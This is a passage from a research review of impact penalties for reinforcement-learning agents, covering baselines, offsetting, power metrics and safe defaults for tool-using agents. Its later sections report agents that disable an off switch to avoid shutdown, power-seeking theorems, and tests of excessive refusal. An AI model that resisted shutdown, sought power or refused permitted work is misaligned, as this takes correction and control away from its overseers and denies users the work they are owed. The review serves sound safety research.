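Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed counting the effects on others directly. They started from a remark by Amodei and colleagues that a side effect everyone likes does not need avoiding. In their main setting, one agent acts and finishes, and then others use the same environment. The acting agent has a list of value functions that the others might have, with a probability P(V) for each function V. When it finishes in state s, it receives an extra reward, which is a "caring coefficient" times one of these quantities:

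average: sum over V of P(V) × V(s)

worst case: the smallest V(s) among the possible value functions

losses only: sum over V of P(V) × min(V(s), V(s₀))

where s₀ is the initial state. The average and the worst case also reward the agent for helping. The losses-only version gives no credit for improvements, and a little algebra connects it to the general form of Krakovna and colleagues:

min(V(s), V(s₀)) = V(s₀) − max(V(s₀) − V(s), 0)

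Apart from the fixed amount V(s₀), this is a penalty on losses in other agents' value functions, with each function weighted by its probability.

The three versions can lead to different behaviour. In one example, several agents each want to play with a doll. If the acting agent uses the average, it leaves the doll near most of the others. If it uses the worst case, it minimizes the distance for whoever is furthest away. If it counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving the doll would make one agent worse off.

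In another test, two agents had to build boxes in the same small world, and both needed the only key. With a caring coefficient close to zero, the first agent left with the key and scored −24, while the second could not finish and scored −123. Returning the key would lower the first agent's score by 1 point and raise the second's by 90, so the first agent began returning it once the coefficient exceeded 1/90. Above a coefficient of 1, it let the second agent go first, which only moved 8 points from the first agent to the second. A small coefficient was therefore enough to produce most of the benefit.

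When an agent considers the interests of two others, protecting one can burden the other. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe an agent that owns a garden on the shortest path to an exit and loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. If the acting agent ignores the owner's losses, it walks through the garden. If it weighs them equally with its own, it goes around. If it gives them ten times that weight, it loses 50 building a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the longer path.

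The published version, *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), tested the proxy itself in a simulated kitchen, where one agent prepared a meal before another used it. The comparison method also counted the next agent's tasks, but valued them as if the acting agent had to do them. When the agents had the same abilities, the methods behaved identically, and both avoided spoiling the food by leaving the fridge open. In two scenarios where the agents' abilities differed, counting the next agent's own values was sometimes better at avoiding harm.

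The hardest part is knowing what other agents value, and these tests made it easy because the acting agent either knew the others' value function for certain or had only a few possibilities to consider. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not try to obtain realistic value functions, and they acknowledged that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. They also noted that an agent could postpone a penalty due at the end of its task by never finishing, but proved that this cannot happen if every step has a negative reward, there is no discounting and some policy always finishes.

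### Imagining oneself in another's place

An agent without access to other people's value functions can use its own and imagine itself in their position. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) took this approach in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, estimating how another agent would fare from the reward the first agent would get in its place. They considered the method a likely complement to general impact penalties. It works poorly when the two agents have different tasks, because a robot trying to reach a door would assume that everyone else is too.

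In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced the agent's task with random goals. Their agent's reward combines the task reward, a penalty for average losses in the agent's own attainable values compared with doing nothing, and an "empathy" term, which is the average change in those values when the agent evaluates them from the other's position.

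The tests were based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent had to reach a target in a small grid that contained vats and, in some versions, a trapped person. In a basic version with a trapped person, an agent with the task reward and the loss penalty left 99.7% of the vats whole and almost never rescued the person. When the empathy term was added, it rescued the person in 99.8% of runs. In a version with nobody to save, an agent with only the task reward and the empathy term smashed nearly every vat, while an agent with all three left 99.2% of them whole.

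Preserving the agent's own options can conflict with helping someone else, because the agent has to destroy a vat to free the person inside. But the empathy term depended on the vats being able to trap the agent too, which let it learn from experience how little anyone can achieve inside one. A robot that could climb out would have learned that being in a vat is harmless. Tong and colleagues assume that the agent and others can expect similar results from interacting with the environment, an assumption that also fails for the robot with no arms.

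### Counting the choices other people have

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to increase the choices available to another agent, the leader. The helper does not need to know what the leader wants, because being able to reach more states helps with most goals. The paper measures choice in three ways. "Discrete choice" is the number of states the leader might reach within n steps. "Entropic choice" is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, which is high when many different states are about equally likely. "Immediate choice" simplifies this to the entropy of the leader's next action.

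In a simulated foraging game where two agents had to cooperate to collect apples, this helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a simpler test, the helper learned to hold a door open so the leader could reach an apple, as long as the helper looked far enough ahead.

In a third environment, the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor, where the leader would have few choices. A helper that had a short horizon and gave weight to later steps blocked the entrance, which left the leader with more choices in the open but kept it from the apple, its only goal. A longer horizon fixed the problem. An earlier method based on empowerment did worse. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried it with three horizons and found none at which the helper both opened the door and kept the corridor clear.

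The blocked corridor shows the danger of treating all of someone else's states alike. Entropy has a further problem, because Franzmeyer and colleagues calculate it from what the leader is likely to do, not from everything it could do. A leader that walks straight to the door it wants has a very predictable next step, so it scores as having almost no choice.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, returned to goals but kept them very simple. Each goal is a set of states that a person might want to bring about, and its value is the probability that they succeed. Values therefore always lie between 0 and 1, which avoids the problem of comparing different people's scales. A person's power is

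power = log₂ (sum over goals g of V(g)^ζ)

where V(g) is the probability of achieving goal g. An exponent ζ above 1 favours reliable options. With ζ at 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses has four possible outcomes, each with a probability of ½ if they choose the right toss. The sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, which makes their power 0 bits.

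The probabilities take account of people's limitations. In the robot's model, people act partly from habit and social norms, make imperfect choices and have limited information. A vase on a shelf that the owner cannot reach, or does not know about, would therefore count as largely lost. People in the model also plan for the worst action the robot has not ruled out, which gives the robot a reason to make commitments and label its buttons clearly.

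Heitzig and Potham combine several people's power with a formula that favours equality. In a simple case, the robot tries to keep the sum of 1/X small, where X is each person's number of certain options. Two people with four options each give ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. If one has eight and the other two, the sum is 0.625, which is worse even though their individual powers add up to 4 bits in both cases.

This proposal is more ambitious than an impact penalty because human power is the robot's entire objective, with no separate task reward. Heitzig and Potham think that increasing such a measure without fully maximizing it might be safer than pursuing a utility function directly. Since the measure depends on what people believe and how they decide, a robot could raise it by changing their beliefs or habits.

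The measure also adds up all the goals before comparing situations, so penalizing any fall in it would miss the same swaps as penalizing lost empowerment. A robot could destroy the owner's vase and replace it with something that has as many uses, without changing the owner's power. Comparing the situations separately for each person and goal would catch the loss, but the designer would then have to choose a weight for every such pair.

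## What to compare the agent's action with

So far, the delivery robot's penalties have compared each route with waiting. This was simple because the robot took a single action in a room where nothing else changed. A real robot takes thousands of actions while people open doors and move furniture, so the designer has to decide what to compare its situation with.

Krakovna and colleagues describe three possible baselines. After the agent has been running for some time, the penalty can compare its present state with

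- the starting state, in which the agent began
- the inaction baseline, which is the state the world would now be in if the agent had taken the no-op at every step
- the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state the world would now be in if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then taken the no-op

In a room where nothing else changes, all three are the same after one action, so the choice among them made no difference for the delivery robot. They differ once other things happen or the agent acts repeatedly.

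### The starting state

The starting state is the easiest baseline to obtain because the designer only has to record it. It works well if the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise, the penalty also counts changes the agent didn't cause.

Suppose the owner gives the vase to a neighbour while the robot is working. The attainable values of arranging flowers and selling the vase fall from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0, which adds 0.35 to the average change over the four auxiliary goals. The robot incurs this penalty even if it waits, but can avoid it by blocking the door. Doing so is interference, which means avoiding a penalty by stopping events the agent did not cause.

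Krakovna and colleagues check for this fault in Sushi, a small test world based on their example of a conveyor-belt restaurant. The customer eats the dish when it reaches the end of the belt. This can't be undone, so it counts as a loss compared with the starting state. The agent can prevent the loss by taking the dish off the belt.

### The world if the agent had never acted

The inaction baseline removes the robot's reason to interfere. If the robot had done nothing all day, the owner would still have given the vase away, so the vase is missing from both sides of the comparison. Some researchers instead compare with what would have happened if the agent had never been deployed. Lindner and colleagues point out that this differs slightly from inaction, because an agent that stands still can affect its surroundings just by being there.

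This baseline is flawed when the agent's task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase is on a conveyor belt and will fall off the end and break at step 4. The episode lasts 20 steps. The agent receives a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt and a penalty of 0.5 for each step at which the world differs from the inaction baseline.

If the agent takes the vase off at step 1 and then stays put, the world differs from the baseline at all 20 steps, because the baseline contains first a vase on the belt and then a broken one. The agent's total is

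50 − 20 × 0.5 = 40

Suppose it instead puts the vase back at step 2. The vase is now two steps behind schedule and breaks at step 6. From then on, both worlds contain a broken vase, so they differ only at steps 1 to 5. The total is

50 − 5 × 0.5 = 47.5

The agent therefore does better by saving the vase, collecting the reward and then letting the vase break. This is offsetting.

No positive penalty, large or small, makes saving the vase for good the best plan. With a penalty of p per step, saving the vase for good yields 50 − 20p and saving it briefly yields 50 − 5p, which is larger for every p above 0. Once p exceeds 10, the agent does nothing and the vase breaks.

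In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner objected more generally that the real world and the imagined one grow more different over time. Eventually, the agent would be trying to preserve opportunities from a course of events that it left long ago.

### Skipping only the last action

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the reason for offsetting by counting each change once, when the agent makes it. The agent is penalized for taking the vase off the belt, but not again while the vase sits safely on the floor. Putting the vase back would be a new change with its own penalty. Turner proved in 2018 that an agent with his version of this penalty cannot reduce its total afterwards, because the total is a sum of amounts that are never negative. An agent might still arrange offsetting in advance.

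This baseline also gives the agent little reason to interfere, because once the owner has given the vase away, it is missing from the next comparison too.

However, the simple form of the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and then waits. Just after the agent puts it there, the vase is whole and the agent could still pick it up, so the agent's options have hardly changed. From then on, the agent waits, as the baseline assumes, so the vase breaks in both cases and the measured impact is zero, which means the agent destroys the vase with almost no penalty.

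The usual fix is for the agent to run two simulations, called inaction rollouts, before comparing the two situations. They predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, starting once from its present state and once from the baseline. In the rollout from the present state, the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks, while in the rollout from the baseline it stays whole because the agent never put it on the belt.

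Krakovna and colleagues replace each value in the penalty with an average over the rollout:

rollout value of s = (1 − γ) × (V(s₀) + γ × V(s₁) + γ² × V(s₂) + …)

Here s₀ is s, s₁ is the state after one no-op, s₂ is the state after two, and so on. The factor 1 − γ keeps the result on the same scale as V.

Suppose a goal that needs the vase is worth 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, the vase breaks after two no-ops, and γ is 0.9. The rollout value from the baseline is 1. From the present state it is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, so putting the vase on the belt has an impact of 0.81. With a longer belt, where the vase breaks after 20 no-ops, the impact would be only about 0.12, because discounting gives later damage less weight.

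Turner and colleagues used a simpler method that compares the two rollouts at a single future step. If they checked five steps ahead, they would fully count the vase that breaks after two steps and miss the one that breaks after 20. Both methods need a model that predicts what happens when the agent does nothing.

### The Sushi, Vase and Box experiment

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three baselines in 2018–19, combining each with unreachability, relative reachability and AUP. They also varied whether the penalty counted only losses or all changes, and whether it discounted distant states (with a factor of 0.99). They left out undiscounted AUP because its values did not converge properly.

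The agent was a tabular Q-learner, which stores a separate estimated value for every pair of state and action. It trained for 10,000 episodes, reducing its random exploration to zero over the first 9,000. For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. They measured performance with a score, hidden from the agent, that reflected what the designer wanted. They scaled the score so that 1 meant desired behaviour and 0 meant undesired, and averaged it over 20 random seeds.

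In Sushi, the agent received a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which took the same number of steps whether or not it removed the dish from the belt. Without a penalty, it scored 0.8. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability and AUP scored 0 because the agent took the dish away from the customer. With either inaction baseline, every measure scored close to 1. Unreachability also passed with the starting state as the baseline, but only because the agent could never return to that state whatever it did. Its penalty was therefore always at the maximum, which made it equivalent to a penalty for moving, according to *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*.

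The Vase world was the conveyor belt from the offsetting example, with a reward of 50 and 20 steps. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, and every penalty did well with the starting-state or stepwise baseline. With the inaction baseline, most penalties made the agent put the vase back. The exceptions were unreachability and relative reachability without discounting, the latter only when it ignored gains. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so these versions do not penalize it and the agent has nothing to offset. AUP sometimes avoided offsetting when it ignored gains, which the researchers attributed to its values not having converged.

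In Box, the earlier example, the agent can push a box to the right or into a corner. The agent earned a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and lost 1 per move, and the path that pushed the box into the corner was slightly shorter. Agents with no penalty or an unreachability penalty scored 0 whatever the baseline, while agents with a relative reachability or AUP penalty scored close to 1 with all three baselines.

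| Measure | Starting state | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Failed Box | Failed Box, and Vase if discounted | Failed Box |
| Relative reachability | Failed Sushi | Failed Vase, unless undiscounted and counting only losses | Passed all three |
| AUP | Failed Sushi | Failed Vase, with mixed results when counting only losses | Passed all three |

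These results support the explanations of interference and offsetting, because each fault appeared with the predicted baseline. They are weaker evidence that the penalties prevent harm. Without a penalty, the agent already behaved well most of the time in Sushi and Vase, so those worlds mainly test whether a penalty introduces a new fault. Only Box tests whether a penalty prevents damage the agent would otherwise do.

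The researchers also used the hidden performance score to choose the penalty weights and gave the agent a perfect model of the no-op. A designer worried about unforeseen damage would have neither the score nor such a model. Another test, which involved an off switch, was mainly about whether a penalty should count gains.

None of the three worlds contained a harmful delayed effect that the agent had to trigger to complete its task and could later undo. The stepwise baseline handles such effects badly, even with rollouts.

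### When an agent should undo its own actions

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to go to a shop. It must open the front door to get out, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house.

Suppose breaking the vase has an impact of 0.5. When the agent opens the door, the wind breaks the vase in the rollout, and the agent is penalized for this impact. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the broken vase is now part of the baseline. Leaving the door open then has an impact of 0, and closing it doesn't cancel the earlier penalty, so the agent will leave it open if closing it takes any time.

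The inaction baseline handles this case correctly because it compares the house with one where the door never opened. The agent can therefore avoid the penalty for a broken vase by closing the door. For this reason, the 2020 paper recommends measuring from the start of the episode, although the earlier experiment had favoured the stepwise baseline.

Closing the door is also offsetting, because it undoes something the agent did. But the agent opened the door only to get to the shop, whereas saving the vase in the conveyor example is the point of the task. The stepwise baseline discourages the agent from undoing either action, and the inaction baseline encourages it to undo both.

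Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the inaction baseline and designing the main reward so that the agent has a reason not to undo the result of the task. In the conveyor example, the designer could replace the single reward of 50 with 2.5 for every step at which the vase is off the belt. Keeping the vase off for 20 steps still yields 50 − 10 = 40. Taking it off at step 1 and putting it back at step 2 now yields 2.5 − 2.5 = 0. The designer has to specify what the task is meant to achieve, but doesn't have to list everything that might go wrong.

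Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding an agent after it finishes its task. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the task might also make it ignore the side effects of the finished state. Some tasks have no finished state, because the agent earns its reward gradually. And an agent that keeps collecting reward after finishing has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

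Their own suggestion is to use a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would not be allowed to undo the consequences of reaching its goal, but it could undo anything else it had changed. They leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a distinct goal, and someone would have to supply the graph.

A designer could also restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. Once the agent had saved the vase and earned the reward, the vase would be safe in the new baseline, so putting it back on the belt would be penalized. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real progress. If the agent received a small reward at every step, the baseline would restart each time and become much like the stepwise one.

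### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The main proposal in the 2020 paper starts from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else later in the same place. Krakovna and colleagues therefore give the agent an extra reward for what it could still do:

extra reward = β × D × average over future tasks i of Vᵢ(s)

Each future task is to reach one particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the target. Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of the target from s. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the present one. The factor D is 1 when the present task ends and 1 − γ before that, as if the task had a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step.

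On its own, this reward leads the agent to interfere. Suppose the world moves from state A to state B by default and can never return, but the agent can hold it in A. Holding it in A keeps both states reachable. With γ at 0.9, the agent does better by doing so unless B is at least ten times as likely as A to be the next target. An agent in a restaurant has the same reason to stop people from eating the food.

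To prevent this, the researchers add an imaginary reference agent that does nothing during the present task. When a future task begins, the real agent and the reference agent both head for the target, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The real agent earns the reward only once both have arrived. If they need n and n′ steps, and chance plays no part, the value of the task is

γ^max(n, n′) = the smaller of γ^n and γ^n′

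Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reference agent needs two steps to complete the task. If the real agent also needs two, the task is worth 0.81. If its earlier actions mean that it now needs five, the task is worth 0.59. If it needs only one, the task is worth 0.81, because it has to wait for the reference agent. If the reference agent can never complete the task, the task is worth 0 whatever the real agent does. By default the customer eats the sushi, so the agent gains nothing by saving the dish for a future task.

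In a deterministic environment, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues also proved that, in such an environment, an agent with no current task can never earn more of the extra reward than it would by following the default policy, so it has no reason to interfere.

Their proof does not cover worlds with chance events. They describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere when the person is about to knock over the vase, but it should not break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases. To do both, it would have to know which case it was in, and the researchers did not see how it could know this outside a simulation.

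They compared the proposal with a reward for reversibility, which values only the ability to return to the starting state. In this version of Sushi, the route that interfered with the dish was longer than the direct one, and in this version of Vase, a vase stood on the shortest path. Two other worlds, called Soko-coin, contained two or three coins behind the same number of boxes. The agent could collect the coins faster by pushing boxes into places where it could never move them again. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode in Sushi and of side effects in the other worlds.

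| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Neural network, no reference agent | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Neural network, with reference agent | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

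The reversibility reward failed wherever the task was irreversible. Collecting a coin made the coin disappear, so the agent lost its extra reward with the first coin and had no further reason to avoid side effects on the boxes. The exact version of the future-task reward with a reference agent avoided every fault but ran out of memory in the largest world. A version that estimated the values with a small neural network could handle that world but made more mistakes. An agent using it still caused about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

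In this experiment, the researchers chose the highest β that let the agent complete its task or, in the neural-network version, earn at least 90% of the full reward. Unlike the hidden score in the earlier experiment, this rule can be used without knowing the side effects beforehand. But none of the worlds contained the open door or the vase on the conveyor belt, so the results do not settle the disagreement about offsetting.

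### When doing nothing is a bad reference

Every inaction baseline relies on the assumption that the agent can safely do nothing. In their earlier paper, Krakovna and colleagues gave the counterexample of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the car is wrecked in the stepwise baseline. The agent therefore incurs no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would do more damage.

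Suppose keeping the seats clean is an auxiliary goal with an attainable value of 0 after a crash, 0.8 after careful driving and 0.2 after driving that spills the coffee. If the penalty counts only losses relative to the crash, both ways of driving have an impact of 0. If it counts all changes, as AUP does, careful driving has an impact of 0.8 and spilling the coffee has an impact of 0.2, so the penalty is lower for the spill.

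Measuring from the start does not always help. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the agent takes over from a human driver, the car is already moving at the start. The designer could replace the no-op with a policy of following the road, but this is hard to define without referring to a particular task. Experts could write a safe default for each application, but this takes time and is not always possible. Lindner and colleagues consider this an open problem that researchers must solve before impact penalties can work in tasks that need continuous control.

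Researchers also disagree about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy. In the 2020 paper, it represents only what happens by default, and a bad outcome of doing nothing is not a side effect because the agent did not cause it. The 2020 paper's view suits a robot added to an office that already functions without it, but not a driver, whom people would hold responsible for a crash caused by letting go of the wheel.

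Rollouts create a similar problem for plans that are dangerous to interrupt. They simulate what would happen if the agent stopped after its latest action, so, as Lindner and colleagues put it, an agent can jump but cannot plan its landing. A surgical robot would get a penalty for its first incision as if it were going to leave the wound open.

Turner saw this as an advantage, because a person might switch the agent off at any moment and the penalty already includes what would follow. In one of his 2018 tests, an agent had to cross the path of a moving dog. It waited until near the end of its plan to enter the path, because stopping there any earlier would have meant running over the dog. But he also listed as an open question how to permit plans that start with a high impact but have a low impact overall.

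Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what would happen if the agent followed its current policy after its latest action, instead of doing nothing. The simulation would then include the surgical robot closing the wound, but the prediction would be wrong if someone switched the robot off halfway through. *Low impact agency* (2023) considers letting the agent choose a plan for a fixed number of steps and comparing the result with doing nothing for the same period. The agent could offset its actions within that period, and the penalty would miss any damage that appeared afterwards. The review still regards this as a possible compromise, because some tasks require a temporary disruption that the agent should undo.

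Doing nothing can also be a poor reference in a world where small causes have large effects. A robot's movement might change next month's weather, so a detailed comparison with inaction would show a large difference after almost any action. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent would then either do nothing or, with a lower penalty weight, have too little reason to avoid real damage. They favour Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of single courses of events. The robot's movement may change which days are wet without changing the chance of rain. Writing in 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that used this method.

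### Default actions for tool-using agents

Many current agents are language models that act by calling software tools, for example to send an email or change a database. Their designers can often specify a more useful default than doing nothing. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging an agent for the risk of each action relative to a "minimal-authority safe default". This default is the action that serves the same intention while committing the agent to as little as possible in the outside world.

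| Intended action | Safe default |
|---|---|
| Send an email | Save a draft |
| Execute a trade | Make a simulated trade |
| Pay an invoice | Draft the payment for approval |
| Delete a database table | Record the proposed change without making it |

The charge, which Chen calls a toll, is

toll = risk of taking the action − risk of taking the safe default

Both risks include what happens if the agent then follows the same fixed policy, so the comparison does not require it to stop after one action. Suppose risk is measured by expected loss. If paying an invoice has an expected loss of 30 because the invoice may be fraudulent, and drafting the payment has an expected loss of 2, the toll for paying is 28. But if a supplier will cut off an essential service unless it receives the money today, drafting might have an expected loss of 50. The difference is then −20, which Chen treats as zero,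 so the agent gets no penalty for paying and no credit for reducing the risk.

Chen requires a contract to fix the default for each action in advance, because otherwise the operator could pick whichever default made the toll smallest. A default fixed in advance can still be wrong, and the size of the toll depends on it. The paper is theoretical and does not claim that tolls make agents safer overall. An agent that faces a toll may refuse to act if there is no safer substitute for the action.

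An agent can be wrong to refuse a task. *AgentBoundary* (2026) defines a safe next action as one that respects the limits on forbidden states and still leaves a way to complete the task. In tests for excessive caution, an agent fails if it refuses or stops when such an action is available and leaves the task unfinished. By this standard, a delivery robot that waited forever would fail because it could have taken the long route.

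*BLINDSPOT* (2026) compares several alternatives that start from the same task history and the same snapshot of the environment. They include narrowing a request to the part that policy permits, asking for clarification, requesting approval, restoring an earlier state, blocking the action and referring it to a human. This comparison resembles the stepwise baseline, but with several possible defaults in place of the no-op.

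*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) compares the permitted actions with each other instead of with a default. It tries each one from a saved checkpoint and has a language model continue the task, recording whether the task succeeds, what the interaction costs and whether a critical error occurs. A second model learns to predict these outcomes, and the agent takes the action with the best predicted combination. Because the simulations continue with a working policy, they can include an action's delayed effects as well as its immediate ones. The designer doesn't have to choose a baseline but does have to define a critical error, and damage outside that definition counts only if it affects success or cost.

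## Whether to penalise gained options as well as lost ones

Some actions leave an agent with more options than the baseline does. Relative reachability ignores these gains, while AUP penalises them. Neither of the delivery robot's routes has produced such a gain so far.

Suppose the robot finds a third route by taking the caretaker's master key, which opens a service corridor that is as quick as the short route and has no vase in it. The robot still has the key after the delivery. With the key, it can fetch water for flowers, show the vase to buyers on every floor and open the cleaning cupboard, so it could achieve those three goals almost immediately and their values round to 1.0. The corridor is also a quick way back to the depot, so the value of returning the parcel stays at 0.8.

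| Action | Main reward | Arrange flowers | Sell the vase | Sweep | Return the parcel | Penalty, losses only | Penalty, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Long route | 9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Short route | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Master key | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.225 |

If only losses count, taking the key has no penalty, and the robot takes it at any penalty weight. If gains count too, the average change is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.225, and the totals are

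master key: 10 − 0.225λ

long route: 9 − 0.1λ

These are equal when λ is 8. Above that, the robot leaves the key on its hook and takes the long route.

It is not obvious that the designer should want this. With the key, the robot makes the delivery as fast as possible and breaks nothing. The case for a penalty depends on what the robot could do with the key later if its reward turns out to be wrong.

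### Why a gain in power might be a warning

Turner and colleagues admit that penalizing gains seems confusing at first, since nobody minds if an agent gets better at the goal it ought to have. They answer that people must also remain able to correct the agent, and an agent can make itself harder to correct by gaining options.

The broader argument is about power, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Power helps with most goals, so an agent with a wrong goal usually has a reason to seek it. A designer can therefore penalise gains in power without knowing what is wrong with the goal.

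One agent can also gain power at another's expense. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, a post in Turner's series *Reframing Impact*, describes two agents, Ogre and Giant, with identical reward functions. They are still rivals because each is rewarded for its own power. Most of Ogre's possible goals need resources that Giant controls, so Ogre can gain power by overthrowing Giant. Similarly, if the building has only one master key, the caretaker loses access when the robot takes it. A penalty based on the robot's own options can count the robot's gain, even though it cannot measure the caretaker's loss.

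The post's conjecture is that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". A catastrophe here is an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want. A goal is aligned if the policies that are optimal for it, and stay optimal as the agent cares more about the future, do what people want. Turner derived the conjecture from two claims:

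- As long as people keep control over the future, they can still achieve much of what they value.
- Realistically, an agent has a reason to take that control away only if it wants power for its own goal.

He supported the first claim by arguing that human values are not so delicate that one bad event ruins everything, and that people who still have energy, resources and time can usually make things better where they are. He was fairly sure of the second claim, except for "evil" goals of harming people for its own sake.

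The conjecture assumes an agent that optimizes a reward in the real world or a similarly complex environment with other agents. It covers a single capable AI, not the combined effects of many people deploying such systems. It also allows exceptions. A goal best served by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless, and an AI that mismanages a power grid could trigger a nuclear war without seeking power. A penalty on power would not prevent such an accident.

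A commenter in the thread *Human values are complicated and fragile* pointed out that the wording does not quite match the intended meaning, which is that if a non-evil goal has a catastrophic optimal policy, power-seeking is the reason. The case for a penalty depends only on this narrower claim. If it is true, removing the incentive to gain power also removes the incentive to cause a catastrophe, no matter how common dangerous goals are.

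Support for the conjecture is mostly informal. At the end of the series, Turner gave it a 70% chance of being true. He and others have proved theorems suggesting that gaining control over the environment is optimal for most goals, but he noted that these cover only optimal policies in fully observable environments, which is unrealistic. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, sets out five challenges to such theorems and argues that they affect a 2021 model by Turner and others. The conjecture gives designers a reason to worry about gains, but it doesn't prove that penalising gains would keep people safe.

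### The off-switch tests

Researchers have tested the narrower argument about correction in a small grid world. Suppose the delivery robot's owner is about to switch it off. If the robot waits, all four attainable values fall to 0, because it can achieve nothing once it is off. If it blocks the switch, they stay at 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Blocking the switch therefore raises the values by an average of 0.725 compared with waiting. A penalty on all changes includes this whole increase, but a penalty on losses alone includes none of it.

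The two-sided penalty doesn't encourage the robot to switch itself off either. If nobody intends to switch it off, switching itself off would lower the same four values to 0 and incur the same penalty of 0.725. The penalty favours whatever would have happened if the robot had done nothing.

A robot that is unsure whether its owner will switch it off gains no advantage by blocking the switch early. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of being switched off, the penalty for blocking the switch is only 0.0725. But blocking it now also preserves only a tenth as much expected reward as it would if shutdown were certain, so the balance between penalty and reward is the same.

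In Correction, a test world from Turner and colleagues, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. The episode ended before it could get there unless it disabled an off switch within the first two steps. The researchers counted leaving the switch alone as the best outcome, even though this meant missing the goal. Krakovna and colleagues tested their own penalties in a version of the same world.

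| Measure | Baseline | Changes counted | Krakovna and colleagues | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Losses | Disabled the switch | Disabled the switch |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | All | Left it alone | – |
| AUP | Inaction | Losses | Disabled the switch | – |
| AUP | Inaction | All | Left it alone | Left it alone |
| AUP | Stepwise | Losses | – | Disabled the switch |
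| AUP | Stepwise | All | – | Left it alone |
| AUP | Starting state | All | Left it alone | Disabled the switch |

With either inaction baseline, the outcome depended on whether the penalty counted gains, as the argument predicts. With the same penalty weight, Turner and colleagues' two-sided stepwise agent completed its task without the side effect in all four of their other test worlds, so the agents that left the switch alone were not just too heavily penalised to do anything.

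The two teams disagree about the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues found that their agent left it alone only when the penalty weight λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues may have found a weight that worked because they used a hidden score to choose their penalty weights.

Counting gains also fails if the comparison looks only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues describe an auxiliary goal that yields 1 for every step the agent is on. With γ at 0.996, as in their tests, disabling the off switch makes this goal worth 1 ÷ (1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing for one step leaves it worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it immediately is therefore 1 instead of about 250. A version of AUP that learned without a model,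 and so could not simulate the shutdown, disabled the switch for this reason.

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner had already given a general condition under which an agent will accept being switched off, whatever its goal. Preventing a shutdown must always carry a scaled penalty above 1. Utilities in that design never exceed 1, so no plan can justify an action with such a penalty. The result covers anything that might disable the agent, not just a designated switch, but the designer still has to ensure that the penalty is large enough.

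Results also depend on how the test world represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that their result did not hold in another world, where an interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. An agent that treats being switched off as a pause may see little difference between its options with and without the switch.

### What a penalty on gains discourages

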